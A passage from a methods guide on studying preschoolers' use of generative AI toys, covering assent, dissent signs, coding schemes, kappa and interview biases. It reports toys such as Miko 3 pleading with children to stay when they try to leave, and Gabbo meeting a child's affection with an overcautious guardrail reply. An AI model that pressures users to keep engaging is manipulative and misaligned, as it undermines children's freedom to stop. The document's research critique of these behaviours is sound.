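Their main tool was the assent mat, a set of illustrations that a researcher goes through with the children at the start of every session. The mat began with five laminated pictures, and the team added a sixth after one of the project's advisory groups of children commented on it. The pictures cover whether the child is happy to be there, what stays private, asking questions, how the researchers will take notes or record, whom to tell about a worry, and the right to stop.

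Some children used the mat to change when or how they took part. One child said they were happy to take part, then remembered an unfinished letter to a pen pal, went back to class and took part the following week. Others agreed to a video recording but didn't want to appear on camera, so they performed with puppets from behind a screen.

The mat had no effect when an adult overruled it. In one secondary school, many pupils said they were not happy to be there because they were missing sport or art. While the researchers were explaining the right to withdraw, the teacher said the class had to stay, and the pupils did the activities. The researchers left the pupils' work out of the data, but the pupils had still been made to take part. Before later sessions, the researchers agreed with teachers on what a child who stopped would do instead, such as reading quietly.

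The team judged the mat a success from its own experience, without a comparison group. Most of the team's detailed examples concern school-age children, and six topics are probably too many for a three-year-old in one sitting. A preschooler most needs the pictures about being happy, recording and stopping.

Research in digital classrooms has looked more closely at nonverbal assent. A team in the south-eastern United States re-examined three of its studies, in which children aged five to seven used e-books, virtual-reality headsets and videos of their own school day. One boy stood back from the headset with his arms crossed. The researcher left him alone, and after watching his classmates, the boy came closer and asked for a turn. A girl shown a clip of her quarrel with a classmate turned away and shook her head, which the researcher accepted as a refusal.

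The team also read excitement, laughter and stomping through virtual rain as signs of continuing assent. That is less convincing, because a child can be absorbed in a game without having agreed to be recorded. The same problem arises with an AI toy, because a child who is enjoying it may have forgotten about the camera.

### An assent session with a four-year-old

Suppose a researcher visits a nursery to watch a four-year-old play with a generative AI toy for fifteen minutes and then ask her a few questions. Her parent has given permission. The researcher initially keeps the toy switched off and in a box, because it could otherwise start recording, or its appeal could influence her, before she has decided whether to take part.

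The researcher begins with an ordinary activity, such as a puzzle, and lets the child decide how close to sit. After a few minutes he brings out a booklet with one picture for each thing that will happen. O'Farrelly and Tatlow-Golden found that booklets worked best one to one, and that children sometimes recognised the researchers from their photographs. Realistic pictures help most with unfamiliar procedures. If the study uses a talking toy, the researcher can also show the child the real camera, which the child may hold, and the box where the toy will go at the end.

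The explanation to the child needs only a few short sentences. The researcher might say that he wants to find out whether this is a good toy for children, that the camera will record what they do, and that the toy will stay at the nursery afterwards. In *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, a 2026 trial of tablet games with children aged four to six, four-year-olds received simpler explanations and more concrete pictures than older children.

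The researcher then checks that the child understands. Children will probably say yes to "Do you understand?" either way, so it is better to ask the child to show what will happen, or what the camera does. *Implicit Statistical Learning Across Modalities and Its Relationship With Reading in Childhood* reports asking children to summarise what they had heard. If the child has it wrong, the researcher can explain once more in a different way. A child who still doesn't understand can't assent, and the session should go ahead only if the ethics committee has allowed for that and the child seems willing.

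A child can choose freely only if she has a real alternative, so the researcher puts the booklet's picture of the toy beside some building blocks and asks which she would like. The nursery teacher stays out of the conversation. "Later" is an acceptable answer, and if there is a sticker, the child gets it whatever she picks. The researcher also tells her that he won't be upset if she doesn't want to play or wants to stop, which made a difference to older children in the 1995 experiments.

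The researcher and the child then agree on a way to stop. He puts a red card on the table and explains that handing it over ends the game. They practise once with the puzzle, and he stops as soon as she hands him the card. The practice addresses the finding that younger children knew they could stop but not how, and lets her see the card work before she needs it.

The researcher checks again that the child wants to continue when the activity changes, most importantly between playing and answering questions. Constant checking could push her into changing her answer. Offering two choices at a natural break ("some questions now, or are we finished?") puts less pressure on her.

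Longer studies need the same check at every visit. In *Exploring Children's Engagement in Monitoring Indoor Air Quality*, a study of technology in the home, four of the 11 children who signed up, all aged six, withdrew within the first few weeks. When children answered "I do not know" to most questions, the researchers reminded them that they could leave.

### Signs of dissent

A child who wants to stop may never touch the red card. Mills and colleagues saw children refuse by walking away, looking unhappy, choosing which researcher to deal with, or staying in the room but only watching. *Developing a prospective ethical governance framework for a discrete choice experiment*, a plan for a study with six- to twelve-year-olds, adds two more signs: repeated requests for reassurance and inconsistent answers. The responses below are cautious ways to handle such signs in a session with an AI toy.

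| What the child does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Shakes her head, pushes the toy away or covers her ears | Switches the toy off and ends the activity without asking for a reason |
| Walks off, or heads for the door or a parent | Lets her go, stops recording and doesn't call her back |
| Cries, freezes or clings to an adult | Ends the session and lets someone she knows comfort her |
| Turns away or crosses her arms | Pauses the toy, waits, then offers once to carry on or do something else |
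| Falls silent or keeps shrugging | Stops asking questions, points to the red card and ends the session if nothing changes |
| Watches without joining in | Lets her watch, doesn't coax her and doesn't treat watching as assent |
| Keeps looking to an adult for reassurance | Takes a break and restarts only if she chooses to |

Most of these signs can also appear in a child who is willing to continue. A child who looks away may be thinking, and a quiet one may always be quiet with strangers. Parents can describe in advance how their child usually behaves when she has had enough. Silence needs particular care, since *Personalized assent for pediatric biobanks* notes that children who know they may refuse still find it hard to say no. When the signs stay unclear, it is better to stop, because losing a few minutes of play does less harm than being kept in a session she wants to leave.

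*The right to refuse* (2026), a review of 26 early-childhood studies, found that most did not mention refusal or treated it as disengagement. Leaving out refusals can also distort an evaluation. If six of 20 children walk away from a toy and researchers describe only the other 14, the toy will look more popular than it was. Researchers can respect a withdrawal by deleting the child's recording and still report, without identifying anyone, how many children stopped and at what point. They should tell parents in the permission form that they will keep this count.

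### What a talking toy adds

Unlike ordinary toys, some AI toys protest when a child stops playing. The Miko 3 robot, for example, urged testers to stay when they tried to leave. If an experimenter's reassurance makes stopping easier, a friendly character's plea could make it harder, especially for a child who thinks the toy will be sad. The researcher should therefore treat the first sign of dissent as final and switch the toy off himself, so that the child doesn't have to refuse it. If the child returns only because the toy begged her to, her return is worth recording as a result but doesn't count as fresh assent.

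Evaluators who want to know how children respond to such pleas can tell parents beforehand, allow a single plea at a planned ending and step in straight afterwards. How long a child keeps playing with a toy like this is weak evidence of whether she is still willing.

Speech raises a different problem because there may be two recordings, one on the researcher's camera and another on a company's servers. A child can understand the camera by looking at its screen. During the e-book study, one child pointed to the camera and asked whether it remembered everything they said. If a child asks this about a toy, the answer depends on the maker's retention policy, which the researcher needs to know before the session. The researcher can also set up the toy with an account without the child's name, keep other children out of range and arrange for the maker to delete the audio if the child or parent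 withdraws.

A child should also know that the character is not a person. The researcher could say that a computer in the toy makes up the words and that nobody is inside. One explanation may not be enough. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied 28 children aged nine to eleven in a group chat with AI characters and found that a character's behaviour affected whether a child perceived it as more like an AI or more like a human. Younger children may need the explanation again after the toy says something that sounds caring.

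Telling children in advance what the toy is can spoil a study of what they believe about it. The researcher can instead call it "a toy that talks", ask what the child thinks it is, and explain afterwards. This withholds information for a quarter of an hour, but the researcher says nothing false. If a child asks directly whether the toy is alive, answering truthfully matters more than the data.

When a hidden operator supplies a toy's words, the child is mistaken about who is listening and may tell the toy something she would not have told a strange adult. Researchers can tell parents the truth before they give permission, so that only the child is deceived. The case for deceiving her is strongest when the operator protects her from untested replies and researchers could not answer their question without deception. They could often avoid deceiving her by using replies from the real product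 that have been checked in advance.

Debriefing means explaining the deception afterwards and looking for any harm it has done. Researchers interviewed 94 children, with an average age of nearly 13, and their parents two and a half years after a study of pain that had used deception. Overall, both groups felt comfortable with the debriefing and reported good experiences of the study. Only 13.8% of the children recalled the deception unprompted. These reassuring results from older children do not transfer easily to preschoolers. A four-year-old who is told that a person was speaking for the toy may conclude that all talking toys have people behind them. Showing her the operator and letting her make the toy speak would probably explain this better than words. The researcher can then ask how she thinks the toy at home or in the shop works.

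Giving up the toy at the end of the session may upset a child who has named or hugged it. The booklet's last page can prepare her by showing the toy going back into its box. A two-minute warning, a chance to say goodbye and an ordinary toy to play with next should also help. The researcher mutes the toy before the goodbye so that the child won't hear any request to stay.

Promising the toy as a gift would avoid the parting, but it would make it harder to refuse and leave the family with a product that has not been fully tested. In a home study lasting several weeks, parents need to know from the start whether and when the toy will be taken back, so that they can prepare the child. The researcher can call the family a day or two after the toy is taken back to find out whether the child is still asking for it.

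## Watching children use the product

Once a child has agreed to play, a researcher can switch on the toy and record how the child responds. Written notes can catch some of the gestures and glances that a transcript leaves out, but two people watching the same child tend to notice different things. Researchers can deal with this through structured observation, in which they plan the situation in advance and record behaviour by fixed rules that a second observer can apply to the same film.

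Informal watching is still useful at the start. In *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026), a study of kindergarten children making music with a robot called Pepper, the researchers took field notes during the first two sessions without a formal coding scheme. They looked at how long a child paid attention and how often the child started an exchange, and planned to refine these indicators later. Notes like these help a team discover which behaviours occur, but they can't establish that one child started more exchanges than another, because the team hasn't yet defined what counts as starting one.

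### Setting up the session

A corner of the child's own nursery is often a better place to test than a laboratory. A laboratory has clean sound and the same furniture for every child, but a quiet room makes speech recognition easier than it would be at home, and a strange room can make a three-year-old cling to her parent. In the nursery, the researcher can use the same mat and the same few objects each time, and can treat background noise as part of the test, provided the recording captures it.

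Researchers need to plan the task as carefully as the room. A child may not pretend at all during fifteen minutes of free play, and the evaluator then learns nothing about how the toy handles pretend play. Researchers therefore create occasions for the behaviour they want to see. They might leave a doll's blanket and an empty cup within reach, or ask the parent to join in halfway through. Xiao and colleagues planned for mistakes in this way in a two-week school workshop, where 76 children aged seven to nine designed AI versions of their own toys. Teachers could make a character give factual errors in selected replies, so the children did not have to wait for errors to arise naturally. Because a blanket and a cup encourage pretend play, the session shows how the toy handles it, but not how often the child would start it at home.

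Two cameras are better than one, with one kept on the child's face and the other on the toy and any adult. A microphone near the toy records its exact words, which observers will need when they judge the child's reaction. If the child has already agreed to the camera, filming can begin during the warm-up puzzle, so observers can see how this child looks and sounds before the toy comes out.

### Writing the coding scheme

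A coding scheme is a written list of the behaviours that observers count, with a definition of each. *Coding Schemes and Observational Measurement* (Bakeman and Quera, 2012) compares it to a telescope or a microscope, because it brings what the researcher wants to study into focus. Observers don't count behaviours that aren't on the list, so a team should write it only after watching some pilot recordings.

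*Study Protocol for the Preschooler Regulation of Emotional Stress (PRES) Procedure* describes one way to develop codes for children's behaviour. Two researchers separately watched ten pilot sessions and listed possible codes every ten seconds. They kept the codes that both had listed and discussed the rest, consulting a senior colleague where necessary. The protocol encouraged them to describe behaviour rather than concepts. For example, "pushes the toy away" is better than "rejects the toy" because it can be confirmed on video without guessing the child's motive.

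*Toys that listen, talk, and play* reviews studies of voice assistants that suggest what to watch for when children use a talking toy. In these studies, when a device misunderstood them, children repeated themselves, spoke louder, reworded the request or added detail, and parents often stepped in to rephrase it. The sample codes below draw partly on this work, and a team would have to test and adjust the codes on its own recordings.

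| Code | Record it when the child | Leave it out when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a question | Asks the toy the same thing again within 15 seconds, in the same words or new ones | The child is chanting the words as a game |
| Turns to a parent | Looks at, speaks to or touches the parent within five seconds of the toy's reply | The parent spoke or moved first |
| Starts pretend play | Gives the toy a role, an imaginary object or an imaginary action | The toy proposed the game, which has its own code |
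| Shows frustration | Groans, complains, or shakes or hits the toy after a reply or a silence | The child is laughing at the same time |
| Discloses a feeling | Tells the toy about a feeling or worry of her own, such as "I'm sad" | The child is speaking for a character, as in "Teddy's sad" |

The exclusions in the last column are important because a child who hits a toy may not be frustrated. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* cites a study by Nomura and colleagues of children who mistreated a humanoid robot in public play settings, often to see how it would respond. The exclusion for laughter will sometimes be wrong too, but at least every observer will apply the same rule.

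Each of these codes needs a second code that records whether the toy took up the child's idea, refused it, ignored it or changed the subject. When a child tells a toy that she is sad, any fault is in the toy's reply. Coding the two together lets an evaluator report, for example, that the toy took up three of a child's eleven invitations to pretend.

*A software‐based observational coding approach for evaluating paediatric dental pain* separates momentary behaviour from behaviour that lasts, so observers count winces but time bouts of crying in seconds. Observers watching a child use an AI system would likewise count repeated questions. Frustration can be momentary or lasting, so researchers have to specify in the coding scheme whether observers count it or time it.

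Observers also need a code for moments when none of the listed activities fits. In *Reading Touch Screen Storybooks with Mothers Negatively Affects 7-Year-Old Readers' Comprehension*, observers gave every moment of a shared reading session one activity code, including "other" for unlisted activities and "obscured" for moments they could not see or hear properly. They used these two codes for less than 0.5% of the time. Observers will need "obscured" far more often with a three-year-old who takes a toy under the table, and without it they would have to guess what the child was doing.

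Finer distinctions capture more but make it harder for observers to agree. In *Development of the Observation Schedule for Children with Autism–Anxiety, Behaviour and Parenting*, the researchers considered recording whether children obeyed clear and unclear commands differently, but settled for a simple count to help observers agree. An evaluator might likewise start with one code for frustration and distinguish between kinds of frustration in a later study.

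### Recording events or intervals

With event sampling, observers note each occurrence of a behaviour and when it happened. With interval sampling, they divide the film into short, equal stretches and mark whether the behaviour occurred in each one. A fifteen-minute session contains 90 ten-second intervals.

Scoring by intervals suits behaviour with no clear start, such as distress, because observers don't have to agree on the second it began. But it distorts duration. A child who groans for one second in each of five intervals scores five, the same as a child who cries without stopping through all five. The *Family Process Code Manual* (1987), from OSLC, a centre in Oregon that studied family behaviour, reports the same problem with an earlier system. That system's six-second units gave only very rough estimates of how long an episode lasted, so the researchers switched to recording when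 each one began and ended.

When observing children with a talking toy, event sampling is usually better than interval sampling for recording repeated questions, disclosures and invitations to pretend, because the order of events matters. The observer needs to know whether the child turned to her mother before or after the toy's strange reply. Interval sampling would show only that both happened in the same interval.

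### Training observers and measuring agreement

New observers begin by learning the manual and coding practice films that the team has already coded. They compare their records with the team's agreed codes, discuss the differences and try again on a new film. If they still disagree about one code, its definition is probably at fault. *Through each other's eyes*, a plan for a measure of how adolescents and parents interact, calls for redefining any behaviour that observers can't agree on. Observers should not know what result the team hopes for, and they should code without talking to each other.

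A second person then codes part of the real material independently. In *Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome*, a second observer coded the first 15 minutes of each participant's session, 8.6% of the total, and the researchers counted two timings within five seconds of each other as agreement. Using the first minutes of every session is convenient but risky with a new toy, because children may behave differently once the surprise has worn off. Randomly chosen extracts would avoid this problem.

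The obvious way to express agreement is the percentage of intervals in which two observers recorded the same thing. Suppose they watch 100 ten-second intervals, nearly 17 minutes of film, and mark whether the child showed distress:

| | Observer B: distress | Observer B: no distress |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer A: distress** | 8 | 4 |
| **Observer A: no distress** | 4 | 84 |

They agree in 8 + 84 = 92 intervals, so raw agreement is 0.92. That looks excellent, but they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, the formula is

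κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 stands for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

P_e is the agreement expected if each observer had placed the same number of marks at random. Each marked distress in 12 of the 100 intervals, so both would mark a given interval with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744. P_e is the sum of these, 0.7888. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1312 / 0.2112, or about 0.62.

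Kappa (0.62) is much lower than raw agreement (0.92) because distress was rare. Two observers who seldom mark distress will usually agree that none occurred, even if they are guessing, so they would be expected to agree by chance in about 79 of the 100 intervals. That leaves only about 21 in which they could do better than chance. If the child had been distressed half the time, and the observers had again agreed in 92 intervals (46 with distress and 46 without), P_e would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

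*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme case from eye examinations of breeding animals. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Almost all of the eyes passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers kept the 53 agreements but rearranged the figures so that about half the eyes passed, kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians disagree about whether such a low value is fair. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the case of kappa's critics, who object that it treats observers as if they were always guessing. Two trained observers who both record a calm child 84 times probably do so because the child is calm, yet kappa gives that agreement little weight. But an evaluator of a toy cares mainly about the few distressed intervals, and the observers agreed on those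 much less often than 92% suggests. Of the 16 intervals in which at least one observer marked distress, both marked it in only eight.

It is therefore worth reporting that figure, called occurrence agreement, alongside kappa. The Rett syndrome researchers did so, and also reported non-occurrence agreement, which measures agreement on when a behaviour was absent. They accepted codes with a kappa above 0.6 and dropped those at 0.40 or below. They kept codes in between only if occurrence or non-occurrence agreement was above 90%. The distress code in the example would pass with its kappa of 0.62, even though the observers disagreed on half the intervals in which either saw distress. Accepting codes for high non-occurrence agreement also makes it easier for rare behaviours to pass, because observers easily agree that nothing happened.

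*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies because they depend on how common the behaviour was, so a pass mark borrowed from another study is a weak guide. Publishing the four numbers in the table lets readers judge the agreement for themselves.

The same caution applies to software that codes video automatically. Its accuracy figure is informative only alongside the number of cases it missed. The University of Oxford's *How AI is reshaping how we understand parent-child interactions* describes a model that identifies poor-quality interactions between mothers and babies with 87% accuracy. In the example above, a program that never marked distress would match Observer A in 88 intervals out of 100 but miss every distressed one.

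Research teams seldom make their coding schemes easy to reuse. *A Review of Behavioral Observation Coding Approaches* finds little consistency among the schemes used for a single stress test for children, even for similar age groups, and urges researchers to publish their schemes in full. *Methodological considerations for observational coding of eating and feeding behaviors in children* reports that few teams in that field have published their manuals in detail, and suggests that some want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators of AI toys each write their own unpublished definition of frustration, nobody will be able to tell whether one toy frustrates children more than another.

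### The Cambridge play sessions

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson at the University of Cambridge ran the main observational study of preschoolers using a commercial generative AI toy. In spring 2025, they introduced the toy, Gabbo, to 14 children aged three to five, according to Wired's *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026). They worked with Babyzone, an early-years charity, at London children's centres, focusing on areas of high social and economic disadvantage. Parents were present and could join in. The researchers filmed the play, which lasted six to fifteen minutes according to AcademicJobs, a careers site. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk.

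The study started from a theory that partners in social play must share an understanding of what they are doing. Pretend play is a demanding case because both partners must accept, for example, that an empty hand holds a present. Gabbo mostly failed to play along. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, recounts that when a child wanted to put Gabbo to bed, it answered that it never got tired. When asked to hold a cushion, it said it couldn't.

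One pretend game did work. Gabbo proposed a countdown for a spaceship and began with "three", a girl continued with "two, one", and the toy finished with "Blast off!" Goodacre suggested to Wired that this game may have worked because the toy had started it. It may also have worked because a countdown consists entirely of words in a fixed order, whereas a game with a present or a cushion requires the toy to treat an imagined or physical action as part of the game. One success isn't enough to separate these explanations, but a planned session could test them by having the toy and the child each propose some games made only of words and some that need an object.

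Playing with other people went badly too. Children of this age like to bring their parents into a game, but Goodacre described three-way turn-taking with Gabbo as virtually impossible. The toy sometimes confused the parent's voice with the child's. It did not listen while it was speaking, which disrupted a counting game, and it interrupted when a child paused for a second to think. Some children carried on anyway, but several became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to hear them.

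Gabbo's replies to children's feelings received the most publicity. When a child said "I love you", the toy answered with a reminder about guidelines. Gibson told Dezeen (*AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, 2026) that the guardrail had perhaps overcompensated. She did not want the toy to return the child's love, but suggested that it might thank the child, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. She added that families would need to test this reply as well.

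When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy Gabbo called itself a "happy little bot" in reply. The researchers worried that this could suggest to the child that his sadness did not matter. Dezeen reports that the toy misheard the boy's words as "you're sad", but Wired describes a parent who said "You're sad" to a child and a toy that took the remark as meant for itself. If these are the same moment, the toy may have heard the words correctly but mistaken who was speaking to whom, which would need a different fix. Only a recording of everyone in the room could show which happened.

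Other conversations ran smoothly, and most children liked Gabbo, though some said they had not enjoyed playing with it. Children hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre stressed that this affection might simply reflect a vivid imagination, but warned that it could also become an unhealthy attachment.

Goodacre and Gibson analysed the sessions qualitatively, using the films and both sets of interviews. The abstract of *A super-duper awesome pet* reports themes including the importance of pretend play, children's wish to include others and their curiosity about what the toy could perceive. It gives no coding scheme, counts or measure of agreement between observers, so "several" frustrated children could mean three or eight, and a second team could not check the figure by recoding the films. Starting without counts is reasonable when nobody knows what children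 will do with a new kind of toy, because it would be difficult to count invitations to pretend, for example, before seeing how children make them to a talking toy. The University of Cambridge says the researchers deliberately kept the study small to observe play in detail and catch nuances that larger studies might miss.

A filmed failure is good evidence that that version of the toy could fail in that way. It is much weaker evidence about how the toy affects play, because the children had no other toy for comparison. A child supplies an ordinary teddy bear's answers, so the bear never refuses an imaginary present, though another four-year-old might well refuse one and argue about it. Without sessions with a teddy bear or another child, nobody can tell whether these children pretended less with Gabbo than they otherwise would have.

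One session also can't show whether frustration fades as children learn to wait their turn or grows as they lose patience, or whether a child who said "I love you" to the toy would soon forget it. Goodacre and Gibson recommend studies that follow children over time.

Curio, which makes Gabbo, told Wired that child safety guides its product development and that it welcomes independent research. It said the technology is still improving on misunderstandings and limits in imaginative play. The company may be right that Gabbo has changed, since almost a year passed between the sessions and the March 2026 report. Checking this would require offering the current version the same imaginary present under the same conditions, which is a practical reason to record the full procedure.

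### Observers, parents and novelty

People behave differently when someone is watching, which psychologists call reactivity. *Why Don't You Act Like This at Home?!* (Thornberry, 2013) examined reactivity in parents and children during coded observations at home. With an AI toy, a parent who knows a developmental psychologist will study the film may be more patient than usual and explain more. A child may glance at the researcher to see whether she is playing correctly. Either would make the toy look better than it is, because an attentive adult repairs many of its mistakes.

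A warm-up period, small cameras and a researcher who sits to one side and looks busy all help reduce the effect of being watched. Families can also film at home without a researcher, though the camera then records siblings, visitors and private conversations. None of these methods removes the effect completely, but a team can check for it by comparing the first minutes of a session with later ones, or a first visit with a third.

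It is usually better for the parent to stay in the room. If the parent leaves, a three-year-old may become upset for reasons unrelated to the toy, and a parent will often notice before a stranger does that the child wants to stop. The Cambridge sessions also depended on parents taking part, since Gabbo's trouble with three-way conversation would not have appeared if each child had played alone. But a parent's help can hide how a child would cope alone, which matters for a toy that companies sell as a companion. A session can cover both cases if the parent spends the first half sitting nearby with a magazine, answering only if the child turns to her, and the second half joining in as she would at home.

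Novelty is harder to deal with because it can push results in either direction. A new talking toy is exciting, so a first session may exaggerate how much a child will like it. Children also don't yet know how to talk to it, so a first session may exaggerate how often the conversation breaks down.

Older children provide some evidence of how fast the mood can change. In October 2025, University of Washington researchers held two sessions in which eight children aged six to eleven played with Curio's Gabbo, Grem and Grok. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes the children as curious at first, asking the toys introductory questions, then testing and provoking them when they kept misunderstanding or behaving unexpectedly. Schlosser's *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys* (2026) reports that the children soon became openly hostile. A recording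 of only the introductions would have shown mostly enthusiasm.

The setting may have encouraged the hostility, however. These children belonged to a standing design group and already knew the adults, who invited them to share what they disliked. The children also worked in small teams, where one child's provocation could amuse another. A three-year-old alone with a toy might respond to the same failures by wandering off. The researchers analysed video and the toys' logs and settled differences over coding by discussion, which doesn't show how much the coders disagreed at first.

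The school workshop by Xiao and colleagues lasted longer, and the children reacted less dramatically. When a character did not match what they expected, the seven- to nine-year-olds typically corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. Having designed the characters themselves probably gave them more reason to be patient. For preschoolers, it is sensible to film the same child on several occasions and report each occasion separately, because an average over four visits would hide that a child loved the toy at first and ignored it a few days later.

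### Attention and benefit

Long before AI toys, television producers had to decide how much a child's interest in a product mattered. The makers of *Sesame Street*, the American programme for preschoolers that began in 1969, tested material on children before broadcasting it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers placed two screens side by side, one showing the programme and the other showing colourful slides from a projector they called the distractor. They noted when children looked away from the programme.

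Liukas adds in *How to get to Sesame Street*, a personal newsletter, that the slide changed every seven and a half seconds and that an episode went out only if it held more than 90% of the children's attention. A one-minute segment would then last for eight slides. If a child turned to two of them, the segment would score 75% for that child, and the producers could see which moments had lost her attention. The 90% threshold is hard to verify because the early work appeared in few formal publications. Anderson and colleagues, in a 1970s study of children's television viewing, call that work informal and unpublished.

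Unlike many evaluations of AI toys, the distractor did not depend on children explaining what they liked, and it gave them something else to look at. This matters because a child in an empty room will watch almost anything. An evaluator can do the same by leaving blocks and a picture book within reach and recording when the child leaves the AI toy for them.

Children who watched the screen were not always looking at the right part of it. When researchers tracked children's eye movements during a segment meant to teach reading, they found that the children watched the faces and ignored the words. The producers replaced the faces with silhouettes, which drew attention back to the letters, and according to the Association for Psychological Science, the children then made the connection.

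An experiment with 72 five-year-olds tested the link between attention and understanding more directly. In *The relationship of visual attention to children's comprehension of television*, half the children watched a 40-minute version of *Sesame Street* in a room with toys and half in a room without them. The children without toys looked at the screen nearly twice as much, but the two groups did equally well on a comprehension test afterwards.

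Within each group, though, children who looked more also understood more. The two results fit together if understanding helps to hold attention. A child looks up when the programme makes sense to her and turns back to her toys when it doesn't. Removing the toys then makes children look more without learning more. An evaluator who found only the correlation might have concluded that a product should keep children looking for as long as possible.

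*Sesame Street*'s researchers measured appeal before a programme was finished and studied learning separately, after broadcast. The Association for Psychological Science's *Science in Educational Media* reports that the learning studies found lasting effects on children's academic skills and social behaviour. The distractor measured only where children were looking, so it could not have shown these effects.

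Attention is an even less reliable guide when a toy can speak. The programme that competed with the slides could not call a child back when she looked away. A toy that asks another question each time the child falls silent, or pleads with her to stay, could hold her attention longer than the blocks or the picture book without being worth more to her. Observers should therefore record who restarted play after each pause, and count the minutes that follow a plea from the toy separately from those the child chose herself.

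## What children say when asked

To find out whether a child thinks a toy can feel a hug, a researcher has to ask her, because a film of her hugging it doesn't show what she thinks. The way the researcher asks can change her answer. A three-year-old may say yes because she agrees, because she didn't understand the question, or because adults usually seem pleased with a yes. Her answers are still worth collecting, since nobody else can report what she thinks, but the researcher needs to know which answer each question makes more likely.

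### Yes-no questions

Yes-no questions are the most common kind in research with preschoolers. In *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) found that 55% of the questions in studies that one leading journal published between 2000 and 2003 were yes-no questions.

Fritzley and Lee (2003), in *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, ran four experiments to see whether children lean towards one answer. They asked two- to five-year-olds questions about familiar and unfamiliar objects, some of them impossible to understand. Two-year-olds showed a yes bias, meaning they tended to say yes whatever the question. Four- and five-year-olds had no bias when they understood the question, but leaned towards no when they didn't. Results for three-year-olds were mixed, which suggests that the way children answer changes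 at about that age.

In an earlier master's thesis with the same title, Fritzley (2000) gives example questions and percentages for 20 children at each year of age. The experimenter held up a red ball and asked "Is this round?", "Is this black?" and "Is this for counbing?" When the object was unfamiliar, such as a tyre pressure gauge, two-year-olds said yes to about 94% of the questions where yes was correct and 71% of those where no was correct. They were only about 1.3 times as likely to say yes when it was correct as when it was wrong, so the researcher could learn almost nothing from a yes. Five-year-olds said yes to 91% of the first kind and 10% of the second, which made them about nine times as likely to say yes when it was correct.

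A child's "no" can also be misleading. If a four-year-old says no to "Does the toy respect your privacy?", she may not know what privacy is. Telling children that they can say "I don't know" doesn't solve this. Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee reminded 120 children three times that they could say it, but only 1.6% of the children's answers were "I don't know".

In that experiment, the researcher did something with an object, such as rolling a ball, and asked whether she had rolled it, bounced it or "twirenoed" it. When she later asked the children to copy her, they reproduced about 95% of the actions. Even the two-year-olds, whose "yes" answers were unreliable, could usually show what they had seen. Besides asking a child whether she woke the toy up, an evaluator can likewise ask her to show how she did it.

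A second experiment, with 80 children, repeated the questions a week later. The children remembered less and said "no" more often. Four- and five-year-olds now leaned towards "no" even on questions they understood, if the questions were about odd actions such as kicking a toothbrush. It is best to ask children about a play session on the same day, because a week later "no, it didn't ask me to stay" could mean that the child has forgotten.

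### Who asks and in what words

*Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers* (Okanda, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) reports that two- and three-year-olds in Canada, Hungary, Japan and Vietnam showed a yes bias when a stranger questioned them. Japanese children of that age also showed it with their mothers. Older Japanese preschoolers sometimes said yes too often to a stranger, but four-year-olds did not do so with their mothers. The researchers suggest that younger children say yes on impulse, while older ones do it out of politeness to an adult they don't know. At the time, nobody had compared children's answers to mothers and strangers in a Western country.

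Okanda and colleagues tested the politeness explanation with 115 Japanese three- and four-year-olds. An adult in the room, an adult on video or a robot on video asked each child about familiar and unfamiliar objects. Three-year-olds had a yes bias in almost every condition, but four-year-olds had one only with the adult in the room. The four-year-olds also said "I don't know" about unfamiliar objects more often to the filmed adult (15 times) than to the live one (three times).

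That is a good argument for reducing the pressure an interviewer exerts, but video is not an ideal substitute for an in-person interviewer. Four-year-olds tended to answer no when either video interviewer asked about unfamiliar objects, and nine other children refused to take part in the video conditions.

Children don't seem to answer more candidly when a robot in the same room asks the questions instead of an adult. In *Children's yes bias and preferences toward others* (Okanda, 2023), a robot and human adults asked children about the interviewer's own good and bad traits. The children answered both in much the same way, and the older ones may have adjusted their answers out of consideration for either. If a company has its toy ask "Do you like playing with me?" and counts the replies, many of the children who say yes could be doing so out of kindness.

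Children's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Most research on yes bias used only positive questions such as "Is it red?", so a child who said yes could have been agreeing with the wording. Mehrani and Peterson (2016), in *Interviewing Preschoolers*, asked 177 Iranian children aged two to six both positive and negative questions about household objects. They chose Persian because its positive and negative questions have the same word order, so neither kind is harder to follow. The children tended to say yes to positive questions and no to negative ones, although the tendency weakened with age. The wording of "Is the toy alive?" therefore encourages children to say yes, and the wording of "The toy isn't alive, is it?" encourages them to say no.

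Negative wording can trouble older children too. In *Animated Scale*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) gave 62 children aged seven to 14 a questionnaire with cartoon characters that nodded or shook their heads to illustrate each answer. The children's answers to a reversed question, where agreeing meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, still fitted poorly with their other answers.

Offering two answers ("Is it a toy or a friend?") prevents children from simply saying yes, but introduces a different bias. *Cake or broccoli?*, a study of how young children answer such questions, reports that they tend to choose the last option. An interviewer can reverse the order for half the children. This stops the bias from favouring one option across the group, but doesn't reveal what any one child meant.

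### The Smileyometer

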